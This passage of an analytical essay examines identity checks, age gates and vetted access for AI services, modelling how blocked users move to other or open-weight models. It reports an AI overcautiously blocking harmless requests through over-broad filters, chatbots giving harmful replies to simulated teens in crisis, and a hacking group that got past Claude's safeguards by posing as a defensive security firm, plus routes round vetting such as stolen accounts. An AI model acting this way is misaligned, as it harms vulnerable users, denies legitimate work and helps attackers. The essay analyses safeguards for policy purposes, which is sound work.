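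Some applicants fail for more mundane reasons. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a member of the programme since April described having to open a new account to meet the security requirements. After they completed the identity check, OpenAI's system told them that it could not verify them or that the account was ineligible. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone who looks for software flaws in return for rewards from the owners), reported that the check kept failing and restarting. These two complaints show that such failures happen, but not how often.

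Defenders who cannot get through the gate have the same alternatives as attackers. A bug bounty hunter who gives up on the identity check may do the same work with an open-weight model. That switch causes little harm, but the hunter probably finds fewer flaws, which is another drawback of the gate.

Anthropic's answer is to give more people the results of a powerful model without access to the model. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes. Security companies are building Mythos into their products in a similar way, so a hospital's staff might receive an alert or a patch but could not ask for an exploit. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Unlike an identity check, sharing only the results limits what malicious customers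 can get even if nobody recognises them as malicious. It is less useful to researchers whose work is to explore a system freely.

### Attackers who can

An identity check establishes a name but reveals little about intentions. OpenAI says on *Request Daybreak Access*, the form companies use to apply for its programme, that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with other safeguards.

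An attacker could get in by using someone else's documents, taking over an approved account, finding a willing insider or setting up a company that looks genuine. The trade in stolen ID scans and verified accounts makes the first of these easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened security on approved accounts. OpenAI's physical keys make it much harder to take over an account remotely. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and access keys that expire within a week, and it limits seats to the named team. These measures don't stop someone who passed the check honestly from selling or misusing their access, but they leave a record that leads back to that person.

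Attackers have already presented themselves as defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive tests. Claude accepted this claim, but it would not be enough to get Red Team Access, which requires evidence that Anthropic can look up for itself. Applicants for Defense Access have less to prove, and the two-day target leaves little time to check what they say.

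The number of approved users also matters. If a programme approves 50 organisations with 20 users each, and one user in 10,000 would misuse the model, there is about a 10% chance that at least one approved user would do so. At the same rate, a programme with 50,000 users should contain about five such people. Wider access helps small defenders but makes it more likely that somebody dangerous gets in. Companies can offset this risk only by monitoring what members do or giving the larger group less powerful tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic do both.

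### How long the lead lasts

A gate can withhold a capability only while no ungated model has it. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate is for general ability, and the lag in a dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. It also counts from a model's public release, so the full gap is longer when a lab first gives the model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

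Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how fast open-weight models can close the gap with closed models in hacking ability. Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. On 3 December it led all open-weight models on one independent index, according to AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and The Next Web reported how this affected the model's score on a hacking test.

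| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a model that gets better at writing software also gets better at breaking it, whatever its maker leaves out.

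The same step may work better for biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model still lacked the filtered knowledge after extensive attempts to retrain it on the subject, and its other abilities did not suffer. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the files can retrain them. The result may not hold for leading models, which can look up missing facts and reason about what they find.

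Kimi's scores give a rough risk ratio if a gated model that refuses nothing would score 95% on the same test and usefulness to an attacker is proportional to the score. Before October, the ratio for an attacker who had to fall back on Kimi's predecessor would have been about 0.35 (33 ÷ 95), so the gate would have removed nearly two-thirds of the harm. Since 4 November the ratio has been about 0.85, so the gate removes about 15%. The true figures could differ a good deal, because an attacker can try a task many times, which favours the weaker model, while the hardest tasks may cause most of the damage, which favours the stronger one.

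About seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's files. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can do what Mythos Preview could, defenders had a seven-month head start; otherwise, they still have one. For some tasks the head start ended much earlier, because an older Kimi model could already identify the flaws that led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

The laboratories also renew their lead by releasing stronger models every few months. A gate on the newest model therefore still withholds some capability, even though last spring's capabilities are now free to download. Defenders need to know whether the newest model can find flaws that the free ones miss, and whether system owners have repaired the flaws that the free ones can already find.

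### What banned users did next

The best evidence of displacement would be a record of what misusers did after a company blocked them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the accounts they ban, which include a few relevant cases.

Some blocked users came back. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It said the accounts were run in networks, and that when it banned one account, a new one replaced it. The laboratories had money and a commercial motive, so they are a poor guide to what a lone criminal would do. But if the accusation is right, getting past one company's gate also helped to shorten the lead over Moonshot's Kimi models.

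Some groups used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, according to OpenAI's October 2025 report. One wrote phishing messages with ChatGPT and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek. Someone who already has accounts with several companies has little switching to do if one of them cuts off access.

The clearest case of a user going elsewhere appears in OpenAI's February 2026 report. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Some weeks later, the user asked for help editing a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Propaganda needs much less skill than hacking, so a weaker model would have served nearly as well.

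Google's reports contain one example of hackers using an open-weight model and one of a criminal tool using commercial models instead. In November 2025 Google described malicious software from APT28, a Russian military hacking group, that requested its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. Nothing suggests that the group had first tried a gated model and failed. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a tool advertised to criminals as a private, custom-built AI, ran on several commercial models, including Google's own Gemini. Its makers presumably found it worth the trouble to get into commercial services even though they could download open-weight models for free.

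These few cases cannot show how often banned users move to other models. A company sees a banned user again only if the person returns and the company recognises them, so it cannot tell who moved to a private copy of Qwen from who gave up. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have more reason to describe the bans that worked. Most of the cases date from before Mythos Preview, when the best models were far less useful to hackers and losing access mattered less to them. Companies could learn more by sharing records of the accounts they ban, which would show how many people one company banned and another then served, but the count would still miss users of open-weight models.

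## Which kinds of gate push the fewest people elsewhere?

How people respond to a gate depends partly on its design. If only one company checks identity, users can switch to any of its rivals. A check on a phone is harder to avoid with a VPN than one on a website, and a chatbot with a restricted version for teenagers can keep users who would leave if the gate were stricter. Hardly anyone has compared these designs for AI, but British copyright cases offer a good test of whether it matters how many services a block covers.

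### Blocking one site or many

From 2011, British courts ordered large internet providers to block certain piracy sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three waves of blocks, which six providers with 98% of the market had to apply. The first, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, with a reported 3.7 million users. Nineteen more sites followed in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

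The blocks applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues relied instead on the fact that a block matters more to someone who often used the blocked sites. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(expected visits) = user effect + month effect + γ × (1 after the block, 0 before) × (monthly visits to the blocked sites before the block)

They did this separately for other piracy sites, VPN sites and paid streaming services. γ measures how much more heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits than light users did. For paid streaming after the 2014 blocks, γ was 0.0104, or about 1% more visits for each monthly visit a user had made to the blocked sites beforehand. Affected users in one of the samples had averaged about 6.5 such visits, so their visits to paid streaming services rose by an estimated 7%. The estimate was 12% among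 people the data covered in every month.

| Block | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Visits rose | Visits rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell at sites that store files, did not fall at torrent sites | Visits rose | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Visits fell | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users went to other piracy sites or used a VPN. When many sites were blocked at once, some users turned to services such as Netflix. Danaher and colleagues think this is because people who have lost all the sites they know must find a new one, learn to use it and risk malware. In 2013 visits fell at the sites that store pirated files, which people had often found through the blocked sites, but not at torrent sites, where users copy files from one another's computers. Fear of the law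 should have reduced both kinds of piracy, so it seems a weaker explanation.

Danaher and colleagues tracked each wave of blocks for only three months, so users may have found new piracy sites later. Visits to unblocked piracy sites were already falling slightly faster among heavy users before the 2014 blocks, so the researchers make no claim about the size of that decline. *Website Blocking Revisited* reports a 22% fall in total piracy among affected users, which may therefore be too high. The research centre behind the study receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, though the researchers say the association had no control over their work.

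Pornhub's withdrawal from US states resembled the 2012 block. Its best-known rivals stayed open and gained about half the time that compliant sites lost. An AI company that introduces checks alone is in a similar position, since many of its users already know two or three other chatbots. If every large chatbot had to check identity, users who refused would have to look for an unfamiliar one, and more people might accept the check or stop using chatbots. This supports Koh's argument for a universal rule.

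Two differences between piracy and AI weaken the comparison. Pirates who gave up could pay a few pounds a month for a service with much of what they wanted, whereas a chatbot user who refuses every check has no such fallback. The British blocks also left the pirated films online. Danaher and colleagues cite studies in which closing Megaupload, a site that stored the files, raised film sales, while closing a German site that only linked to files led to new linking sites. Closing a site can't remove an open-weight model, because thousands of people may already have its files.

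### Reaching services that ignore the law

British courts directed their orders at internet providers in Britain, so they did not need the piracy sites to cooperate. US states have mostly pursued the pornography sites themselves, many of which belong to foreign companies.

Florida's age verification law took effect on 1 January 2025. Attorney General James Uthmeier wrote to two porn site operators in April, and when they changed nothing, he sued the operators of XVideos, XNXX and several other sites in August. The state is seeking fines of up to $50,000 per violation and court orders requiring the sites to comply. The law requires "anonymous age verification", according to Biometric Update's *Florida AG sues porn sites for ignoring age verification law*, so the state is not asking the sites to collect names.

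Such suits can fail, as one did in Kansas in June 2026, when a federal judge dismissed a claim on behalf of a minor because the court had no jurisdiction over the foreign company that ran the site (McGrady 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses NCOSE AV Lawsuit Filed in Kansas*). That was a private claim, and a state that enforces its own law may do better. But even if the state wins, it must collect money from a company with few or no assets in the United States.

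Utah tried to stop people from using VPNs to avoid its checks by requiring porn sites to verify where their visitors really are. A federal judge blocked the law because it would burden commerce between states (Fisher, 2026, *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*). Ten days later the case was on hold because the legislature may change the law (Winslow, 2026, *Pornhub's lawsuit against Utah is on hold*). The judge's reasoning could also cause problems for similar laws in other states, because a site can hardly identify which VPN users are in the state without also checking people who are not.

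Laws on chatbots should be easier to enforce against the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American and have a lot to lose in New York. A small companion app based abroad has much less to lose there, so enforcement against it may depend on intermediaries such as payment firms and app stores.

### Checks in the app store or on the phone

An app store can block a child from downloading an app even if the app's maker doesn't cooperate. Since April, Singapore has required app stores to keep under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps, such as dating services, Koh reports. The stores may establish age from an identity document, a credit card, a face scan or patterns of use. However, these checks don't stop a child from opening a chatbot's website in a browser.

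The phone's operating system can also hold the user's age. Lueks and colleagues describe a device that determines age once, ideally without sending data off the device, and then signals to each service whether its owner is old enough. The service has almost nothing to build and never sees a document.

A VPN is less useful against a check that relies on the age stored on a phone, because it doesn't change that age or the country of the owner's Apple or Google account. Lueks and colleagues point out that moving an account to another country is much harder than using a VPN to reach a pornography site. But the VPN route closes fully only if services respect the age signal everywhere. If they ask for it only where the law requires, a visitor who appears to be elsewhere may never have to provide it.

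| Where the check takes place | VPN | Noncompliant service | Adult who helps a child once | Open-weight model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, at every visit | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Open |
| Website, stored with an account | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| App store | Mostly closed | Closed for apps, open for websites | Open | Open |
| Age signal from the device | Closed if services always respect it | Open | Open | Open |

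One-time checks are easier for a child to get past with help. If an adult sets up a phone as their own and gives it to a child, the child can use every service that relies on the phone's age check, possibly for years. If a website checked at every visit, the adult would have to be present each time, but few people would put up with such frequent checks. Software that keeps estimating age from behaviour might detect the change of user, but it would have to monitor everyone.

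The checks in every row miss open-weight models, because no service is involved that could ask for the signal. The downloads that matter most also tend to happen on desktop computers, where app stores control less. Lawmakers could extend the rules to all computers. Lueks and colleagues cite a California law that makes operating systems collect a user's age at set-up, but they worry that extending the rules would burden volunteer projects such as Linux, and that device checks in general would give Apple and Google more power.

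### Proving age without giving a name

Some people refuse a check because they don't want a chatbot company, or its vendor, to hold their passport. Cryptographers have known since the early 2000s how to prove a fact about a person without revealing who they are. Lueks and colleagues describe the method, which for a customer of a bank would work like this:

1. She logs in to her bank, which already knows her date of birth, and asks for an age credential.
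2. The bank puts her date of birth in a small file, adds a digital signature that only the bank can produce, and sends the file to a wallet app on her phone.
3. Later, a chatbot asks her to prove that she is over 18.
4. Her phone calculates a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that shows the wallet holds a file with a valid signature and a date at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or anything else in the file.
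5. The chatbot company checks the proof with a key that the bank has published, so it never has to contact the bank.

The bank knows a user's name but not which chatbot she uses. The chatbot company learns that someone with a credential from that bank is over 18. Her phone produces a different proof each time, so the company cannot link her visits, and the bank could not identify her even if it saw the company's records. The check creates no new store of documents for thieves to copy.

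A simpler scheme replaces the proof with a batch of single-use vouchers, each with its own serial number. The chatbot company still learns only that the holder is over 18. But the bank knows which numbers it gave to whom, so anyone who obtained both the bank's and the company's records could identify who made each visit.

In March 2026, five EU member states were piloting an age-proof app, sometimes called a "mini wallet". Lueks and colleagues criticised it that month for not guaranteeing unlinkability, which means that nobody can connect a proof to a person or to that person's other proofs. EU rules require the full digital identity wallet to provide unlinkability. Until the app meets that standard, users have to trust the organisations involved not to compare records, and people who refuse checks tend to lack that trust.

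Users can also get these credentials only if someone can vouch for them. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults, and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds, have no driving licence or similar photo ID. In Europe, a foreign resident may lack the national document that the easiest route requires, and would then have to use a less private route or go without.

It is unclear how many people would stay if the check were private. Louisiana's unusually private system seems to have led fewer people to look for a VPN, but searches for Pornhub fell about as much there as elsewhere. Privacy may therefore have reduced circumvention without persuading more people to stay.

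Anonymous checks work better for enforcing age limits than for preventing misuse. If a company cannot link two visits by the same person, it cannot recognise someone it has banned, and it cannot attach a name to a dangerous request. However, an anonymous credential could prove nationality or residence as easily as age. Lueks and colleagues see this as a danger because governments could use the same tools to shut out other groups. But an AI company that must exclude users from certain countries could do so this way without collecting passports.

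### A restricted version for teenagers

ChatGPT's restricted version for teenagers took its current form in August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. This version limits sexual and violent material, refuses romantic role-play, suggests breaks, and steers homework questions towards step-by-step help. OpenAI said it was also adding alerts about eating disorders to its parental controls.

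OpenAI's age-prediction software uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active, what topics they raise and what age they have given. When these signals are inconclusive, it defaults to the teenage version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). An adult wrongly given this version can keep using it with the restrictions or send Persona a selfie or an identity document, which Persona deletes within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the document.

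Any age estimate has a threshold, and a stricter one catches more children but flags more adults. Anthropic disables accounts that it believes belong to minors, so an adult it misjudges may lose their work. OpenAI can set a stricter threshold because a misjudged adult loses only some features. Some adults still resent being misjudged, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who were stuck in the teenage version and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy.

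OpenAI has not included error rates in its explanations of age prediction. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. The system took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, at a time when ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. If that rate applied to all of them, 12 million would have had the adult version. The true number was probably smaller, since teenagers who gave their real age did not depend on the estimate. The report concerned plans for an "adult mode" with erotic content. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* describes warnings inside the company that minors would get into it. OpenAI has since postponed the mode indefinitely.

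Outside testers found larger gaps. The charity Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after the August launch and published the results in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Over many days, ChatGPT never moved test accounts registered to adults to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The software may need a longer history than a test account has, but a teenager who gives a false age would have the adult version in the meantime.

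The teenage version also failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the situations that called for it, though it kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers who talked about self-harm for up to an hour on new, parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute, which takes some money from the companies whose products it tests, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it improves.

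Whether that would make them safer depends on where they went. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, companion apps responded appropriately to teenagers in crisis about one time in five. The two studies used different tests and standards, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but a version that handles somewhat under three-quarters of crises is probably much safer than a companion app. For a teenager who would otherwise use no chatbot, the institute's advice makes more sense.

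A restricted version should lose fewer users than a ban, but those who leave may be the ones it was most meant to protect. A teenager who wants help with algebra has no reason to leave ChatGPT for Teens, but one who wants a romantic chatbot won't find one there and has a reason to look elsewhere.

### Judging the request

Some safeguards need no information about the user. A company can refuse dangerous requests from everyone, or send them to a model that can do less harm. Sending each message to a suitable model is already routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one based on the type of conversation, its difficulty and the user's stated wishes. Anthropic sends some of Fable 5's biology and security requests to a weaker model for safety.

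This approach loses few ordinary users, because most of them never make a request that triggers it. It creates no store of identity documents, and it works equally well on criminals who could pass an identity check. Someone whose request fails can try another company, but the rest of their use stays on the supervised service.

Filters burden people whose harmless requests look dangerous, and there are many of them because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it stopped would be harmless. Fable's first biology filter seems to have made many such mistakes, judging by how far Anthropic later narrowed it.

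These mistakes do less harm when the request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. This is still a poor solution for virologists and penetration testers, whose ordinary work often looks dangerous. They need vetted access, but everyone else can then use the service without a check.

The same choice arises for children. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Koh that safety filters designed for young people should be the default for all users. Children could not then escape them by lying about their age. But adults would lose whatever the filters remove, and those who wanted it back would have to prove their age or find another chatbot.

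### Leaving it to parents

Some critics would rather not check users at all. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that US lawmakers are copying failed social media rules in nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits, and recommends parental controls, standards for conversations in which a child mentions suicide, and clear labels on paid content.

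Its main proposal is a "child flag" that a parent can switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block any device that had it. Unlike an age check, this approach treats users as adults by default. No adult would have to show a document, so the flag should push almost no adults elsewhere. Noncompliant services could still ignore it.

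Parental controls on the device avoid this last weakness because they can block a site or app without its cooperation and prevent a child from installing a VPN. Lueks and colleagues rank them first among the methods they compare, ahead of checks on the device and anonymous credentials. They reason that children can get around intrusive checks about as easily as mild ones, so lawmakers should choose the methods that do the least damage to everyone else. They make an exception where the law forbids a service to give minors certain material, because the service then needs proof of age. They think it should accept nothing weaker than anonymous credentials. New York's chatbot law places a similar requirement on operators.

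However, many parents do not use the controls. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute in which about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. In another survey, by Ipsos, only about a quarter used the controls on apps such as X, and 60% of those who did not said they trusted their children to make good decisions. Others fear that supervision would damage that trust, or cannot work out the settings. Some teenagers also need a chatbot for questions they cannot safely ask at home, for example about being gay, and a parent's control could cut them off. At these rates, even controls that worked perfectly would protect only about half of children, and would miss most of those whose parents pay little attention to what they do online.

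## What do the figures imply for a gate on AI?

Nobody has measured how an identity gate on an AI service affects total harm. But combining the figures on pornography laws, chatbots and breaches in one formula can show which matter most and which missing values have to be guessed.

### The formula

Let 1 stand for all the harm connected with a service before the gate. Afterwards, that harm changes according to how people respond.

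| Response | Share of the earlier harm | Harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an alternative | s | s × r |
| Stop | q | 0 |
| Pass the check | v | v × (1 − e) |
| Circumvent the check | The rest: 1 − s − q − v | Unchanged |

Here r is the risk ratio, and e is the fraction by which harm falls among people who pass, for example because their name is now attached to what they do. The formula assumes that people who get around the check carry on exactly as before. The check also has a cost of its own, p, which includes leaked documents and wrongful lockouts. Adding up the last column, adding p and subtracting the original 1 gives:

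change in harm = s(r − 1) − q − v·e + p

People who move add harm if the alternative is riskier and remove some if it is safer. People who stop remove all of theirs. A negative result means that the gate reduces harm, and the result is zero at the break-even risk ratio:

break-even r = 1 + (q + v·e − p) ÷ s

### Trying it on the pornography laws

In the Comscore panel that Brown and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the time on compliant sites moved to noncompliant ones (s) and another fifth stopped (q), so s and q are both about 0.205. Few people passed a check, so v is set to zero. The study did not measure e or p, so they are also set to zero.

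The break-even ratio is then 2. Harm falls by about 10% if the alternative is 1.5 times as harmful, stays the same if it is twice as harmful, and rises by about 20% if it is three times as harmful. The 59% of time that continued through circumvention makes these changes smaller but does not affect the break-even ratio.

Sampling error alone makes the break-even ratio uncertain. The drop in time on compliant sites is estimated fairly precisely, but the split between time that moved elsewhere and time that stopped is not. If the errors for XVideos and XNXX are independent, the weekly time that moved, about 0.49 minutes per device, could range from 0.29 to 0.66 minutes, which puts the break-even ratio between about 3.3 and 1.5. Age may matter too. Brown and colleagues found that 18- to 24-year-olds stopped less than 25- to 44-year-olds, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but that computers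 in households with children showed more stopping than computers in households without. The first finding suggests that teenagers might be less likely to stop, and the second that they might be more likely to.

### Age checks on a companion chatbot

One example is a rule like Character.AI's bar on open-ended chat for under-18s. It is meant to protect teenagers, so the starting harm of 1 includes only harm to them. No teenager can legitimately get through, so v is zero, and teenagers who pass as adults count as circumventers.

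The share of minors who get past age checks on chatbots is unknown. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age was easy, but has only anecdotal evidence that minors still get in. The estimate therefore relies on figures from other age restrictions. It assumes a circumvention rate of 50%, a little below the 59% on compliant adult sites, and a 20% drop in use, which is within the 5% to 25% range for Australia's social media ban. The remaining 30% is assumed to move to other chatbots. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) predicts that users may turn to less regulated platforms if chatbots become much more restrictive, but does not estimate how many.

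The evidence on the risk ratio is better. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations with chatbots, each 20 turns long. Another model counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as confirming a harmful belief or encouraging the person to act. The Character.AI figure below is the average for the three characters they tested, and the Gemini figure is derived from the average for general assistants.

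| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | 16.1 |
| Replika | 12.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 |

When the simulated teenagers had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours and general assistants 4.2. A teenager who switched from a companion app to a general assistant would have a risk ratio of about 0.4. If a third of those who left a companion app switched to a general assistant and the rest switched to an equally risky companion app, the average ratio would be 0.8.

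Some users may choose an app with no moderation, which nobody seems to have tested. Such an app can't give harmful replies many times more often than Character.AI, because *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that Character.AI already gave them in 35.7% of simulated exchanges. An app that gave them every time would have a ratio of 2.8. Each reply could still be more harmful, so 2.0 is a reasonable upper limit for the average.

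The cost of checking should be small. Under-18s were less than a tenth of Character.AI's users, so there are about ten people to check for every teenager. If all of them sent a document to a vendor that kept it for a year, the breach cost estimated earlier, 42 cents per person, would total $4.20 per teenager. If a teenager's use does $420 worth of harm, which is a guess, that cost is 1% of the harm.

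The result is 0.30 × (0.8 − 1) − 0.20 + 0.01 = −0.25, so harm to teenagers falls by about a quarter. The gate would do more harm than good above a risk ratio of about 1.6.

This may be too favourable, because the formula assumes that harm stays the same for teenagers who pass as adults and so lose the app's protections for minors. If this group accounted for half of the earlier harm, harm within it would have to rise by 50% to cancel the benefit.

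### ID checks on a general assistant

If a company required every adult user of its assistant to show an identity document, the share who would comply would be the hardest figure to estimate from studies of other settings. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, told 1,635 people that they had to prove their age before watching clips from R-rated films. The participants did not know that the age-check service was a mock-up that sent no data anywhere.

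| Check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face | 51% |
| Government ID | 23% to 27% |
| Government ID and a live face check | 18% |

Promising to delete the data afterwards made no significant difference. The last row is closest to what Claude users may face, but someone who pays for an assistant and uses it every day has far more reason to comply than someone who clicked on an advert. Surveys suggest higher completion rates for things people want more. In one cited on Eric Goldman's blog, 22% said that if they faced an age check when buying alcohol online, they would do something other than complete it, so up to 78% would complete it. The estimate here is that 60% would complete a check, with a range from 20% to 80%.

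Most of the other 40% would probably move, since a VPN does little to get around a document check that applies in every country. The estimate assumes that 30% move, 5% stop and 5% get back in some other way, such as through a reseller.

The evidence on e comes from South Korea, which from July 2007 made people verify their identity before posting on its largest websites, though most sites still let them post under a nickname. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim found that swearing and slander on two political forums fell among people who posted often, but not substantially among those who posted less. Other studies found almost no effect. Caragliano, in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, cites one in which malicious posts stayed at about 5% of the total, and Poynter (2012) reports the Korean regulator's finding that they fell by only 0.9%. Fraud carries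 heavier penalties than insults, so having to give a name might deter it more. The estimate uses 0.05 for e, with a range from 0 to 0.15.

South Korea also shows that p is not always negligible. Caragliano reports that hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users of one social network while the law was in force. The estimate again uses a cost of 1%, which equals the 42-cent breach cost if the average user is responsible for $42 of harm a year.

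With the risk ratio of 1.2 estimated earlier for adults who leave, the result is 0.30 × 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.01 = −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The break-even ratio is only about 1.2.

The ratio also depends on how safe the gated service was, because that service's own harm is the denominator. On *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety problems, Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of prompts and GPT-5.4 on 58.0%, while Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30%. Someone who left Fable 5 for one of those three would face at least 13 times the failure rate, while someone who left GPT-5.4 would find a lower failure rate almost anywhere else. Child safety is only part of the harm an assistant can do, but the same pattern appears in the crisis conversations. A gate that drives people away can therefore do more harm when the company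 has strong safeguards.

The risk also depends on which open-weight model users switch to. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety test, Qwen3.5 gave unsafe answers to 11% of questions and Kimi-K2.5 to 28%.

The result would differ if a rule covered every large assistant, because people who refused the check would have fewer alternatives. If 65% passed, 20% stopped, 10% moved to services with a risk ratio of 2.1 and 5% got around the check, harm would fall by about 11%. These shares are guesses, though evidence from the British piracy blocks points the same way.

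Selective checks need a different comparison, because Anthropic would otherwise ban some of the accounts it checks. If a ban would have sent a user to a riskier service, it is better for them to pass a check and stay where Anthropic can monitor them.

### Vetted access to a cyber model

For a model that can find and exploit software flaws, the starting value of 1 is the harm attackers would do if anyone could use it. No published study shows how attackers respond to vetting, so the shares in this estimate are guesses. It assumes that 60% of attackers switch to a weaker model, 5% give up, 30% get in with stolen or borrowed accounts, and 5% win approval. It also assumes that monitoring halves the harm done by those who win approval.

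The risk ratio, estimated from the Kimi models' hacking scores, was about 0.35 until November and has been about 0.85 since. Both figures are below 1, so switching itself reduces harm.

The downside of checking is larger in this case because it includes attacks that defenders excluded by vetting would have prevented. At a guess of 5%, harm falls by about 42% with a ratio of 0.35 and about 12% with a ratio of 0.85.

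When the gated model is well ahead, circumventers cause most of the remaining harm. At 0.35, they account for 0.30, and people who switched to a weaker model account for only 0.21, although there are twice as many of them. Better account security is then worth more than anything that affects the people who switched. At 0.85, the people who switched account for 0.51, and the gate can do little about that harm.

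On these guesses, an attacker whom the company approves and monitors does half the usual harm, while one who turns to the new Kimi does 85% of it. So once free models are nearly as good, turning away a doubtful applicant may be worse than admitting them under close supervision. This depends on how well the monitoring works.

### Which inputs decide the result

None of the inputs comes from people who faced an identity check on an AI service. In the table, "tested" figures come from researchers' tests of chatbots in simulated conversations, "borrowed" figures come from other settings, and the rest are guesses. Ranges are in brackets.

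| Input | Companion app, teenagers | General assistant, ID check | Cyber model, vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, move | 0.30, guess | 0.30, guess | 0.60, guess |
| q, stop | 0.20 (0.05–0.35), borrowed | 0.05 (0–0.15), guess | 0.05 (0–0.20), guess |
| v, pass | 0 | 0.60 (0.20–0.80), borrowed | 0.05 (0–0.20), guess |
| Circumvent | 0.50, borrowed | 0.05, guess | 0.30, guess |
| r, risk ratio | 0.8 (0.4–2.0), tested except for the top | 1.2 (0.8–2.1), partly tested | 0.85 (0.35–1.0), borrowed from one hacking test |
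| e, fall in harm | – | 0.05 (0–0.15), borrowed | 0.5 (0–1), guess |
| p, cost | 0.01 (0–0.03), guess | 0.01 (0–0.03), guess | 0.05 (0–0.20), guess |

The next table shows how the change in harm varies when one input goes to the end of its range. If more people stop, fewer move. For the assistant, people who don't pass keep the same split between moving, stopping and circumventing. For the cyber model, any additional people approved would otherwise have moved.

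| What changes | Companion app | General assistant | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −25% | −1% | −12% |
| r at its lowest | −37% | −13% | −42% |
| r at its highest | +11% | +26% | −3% |
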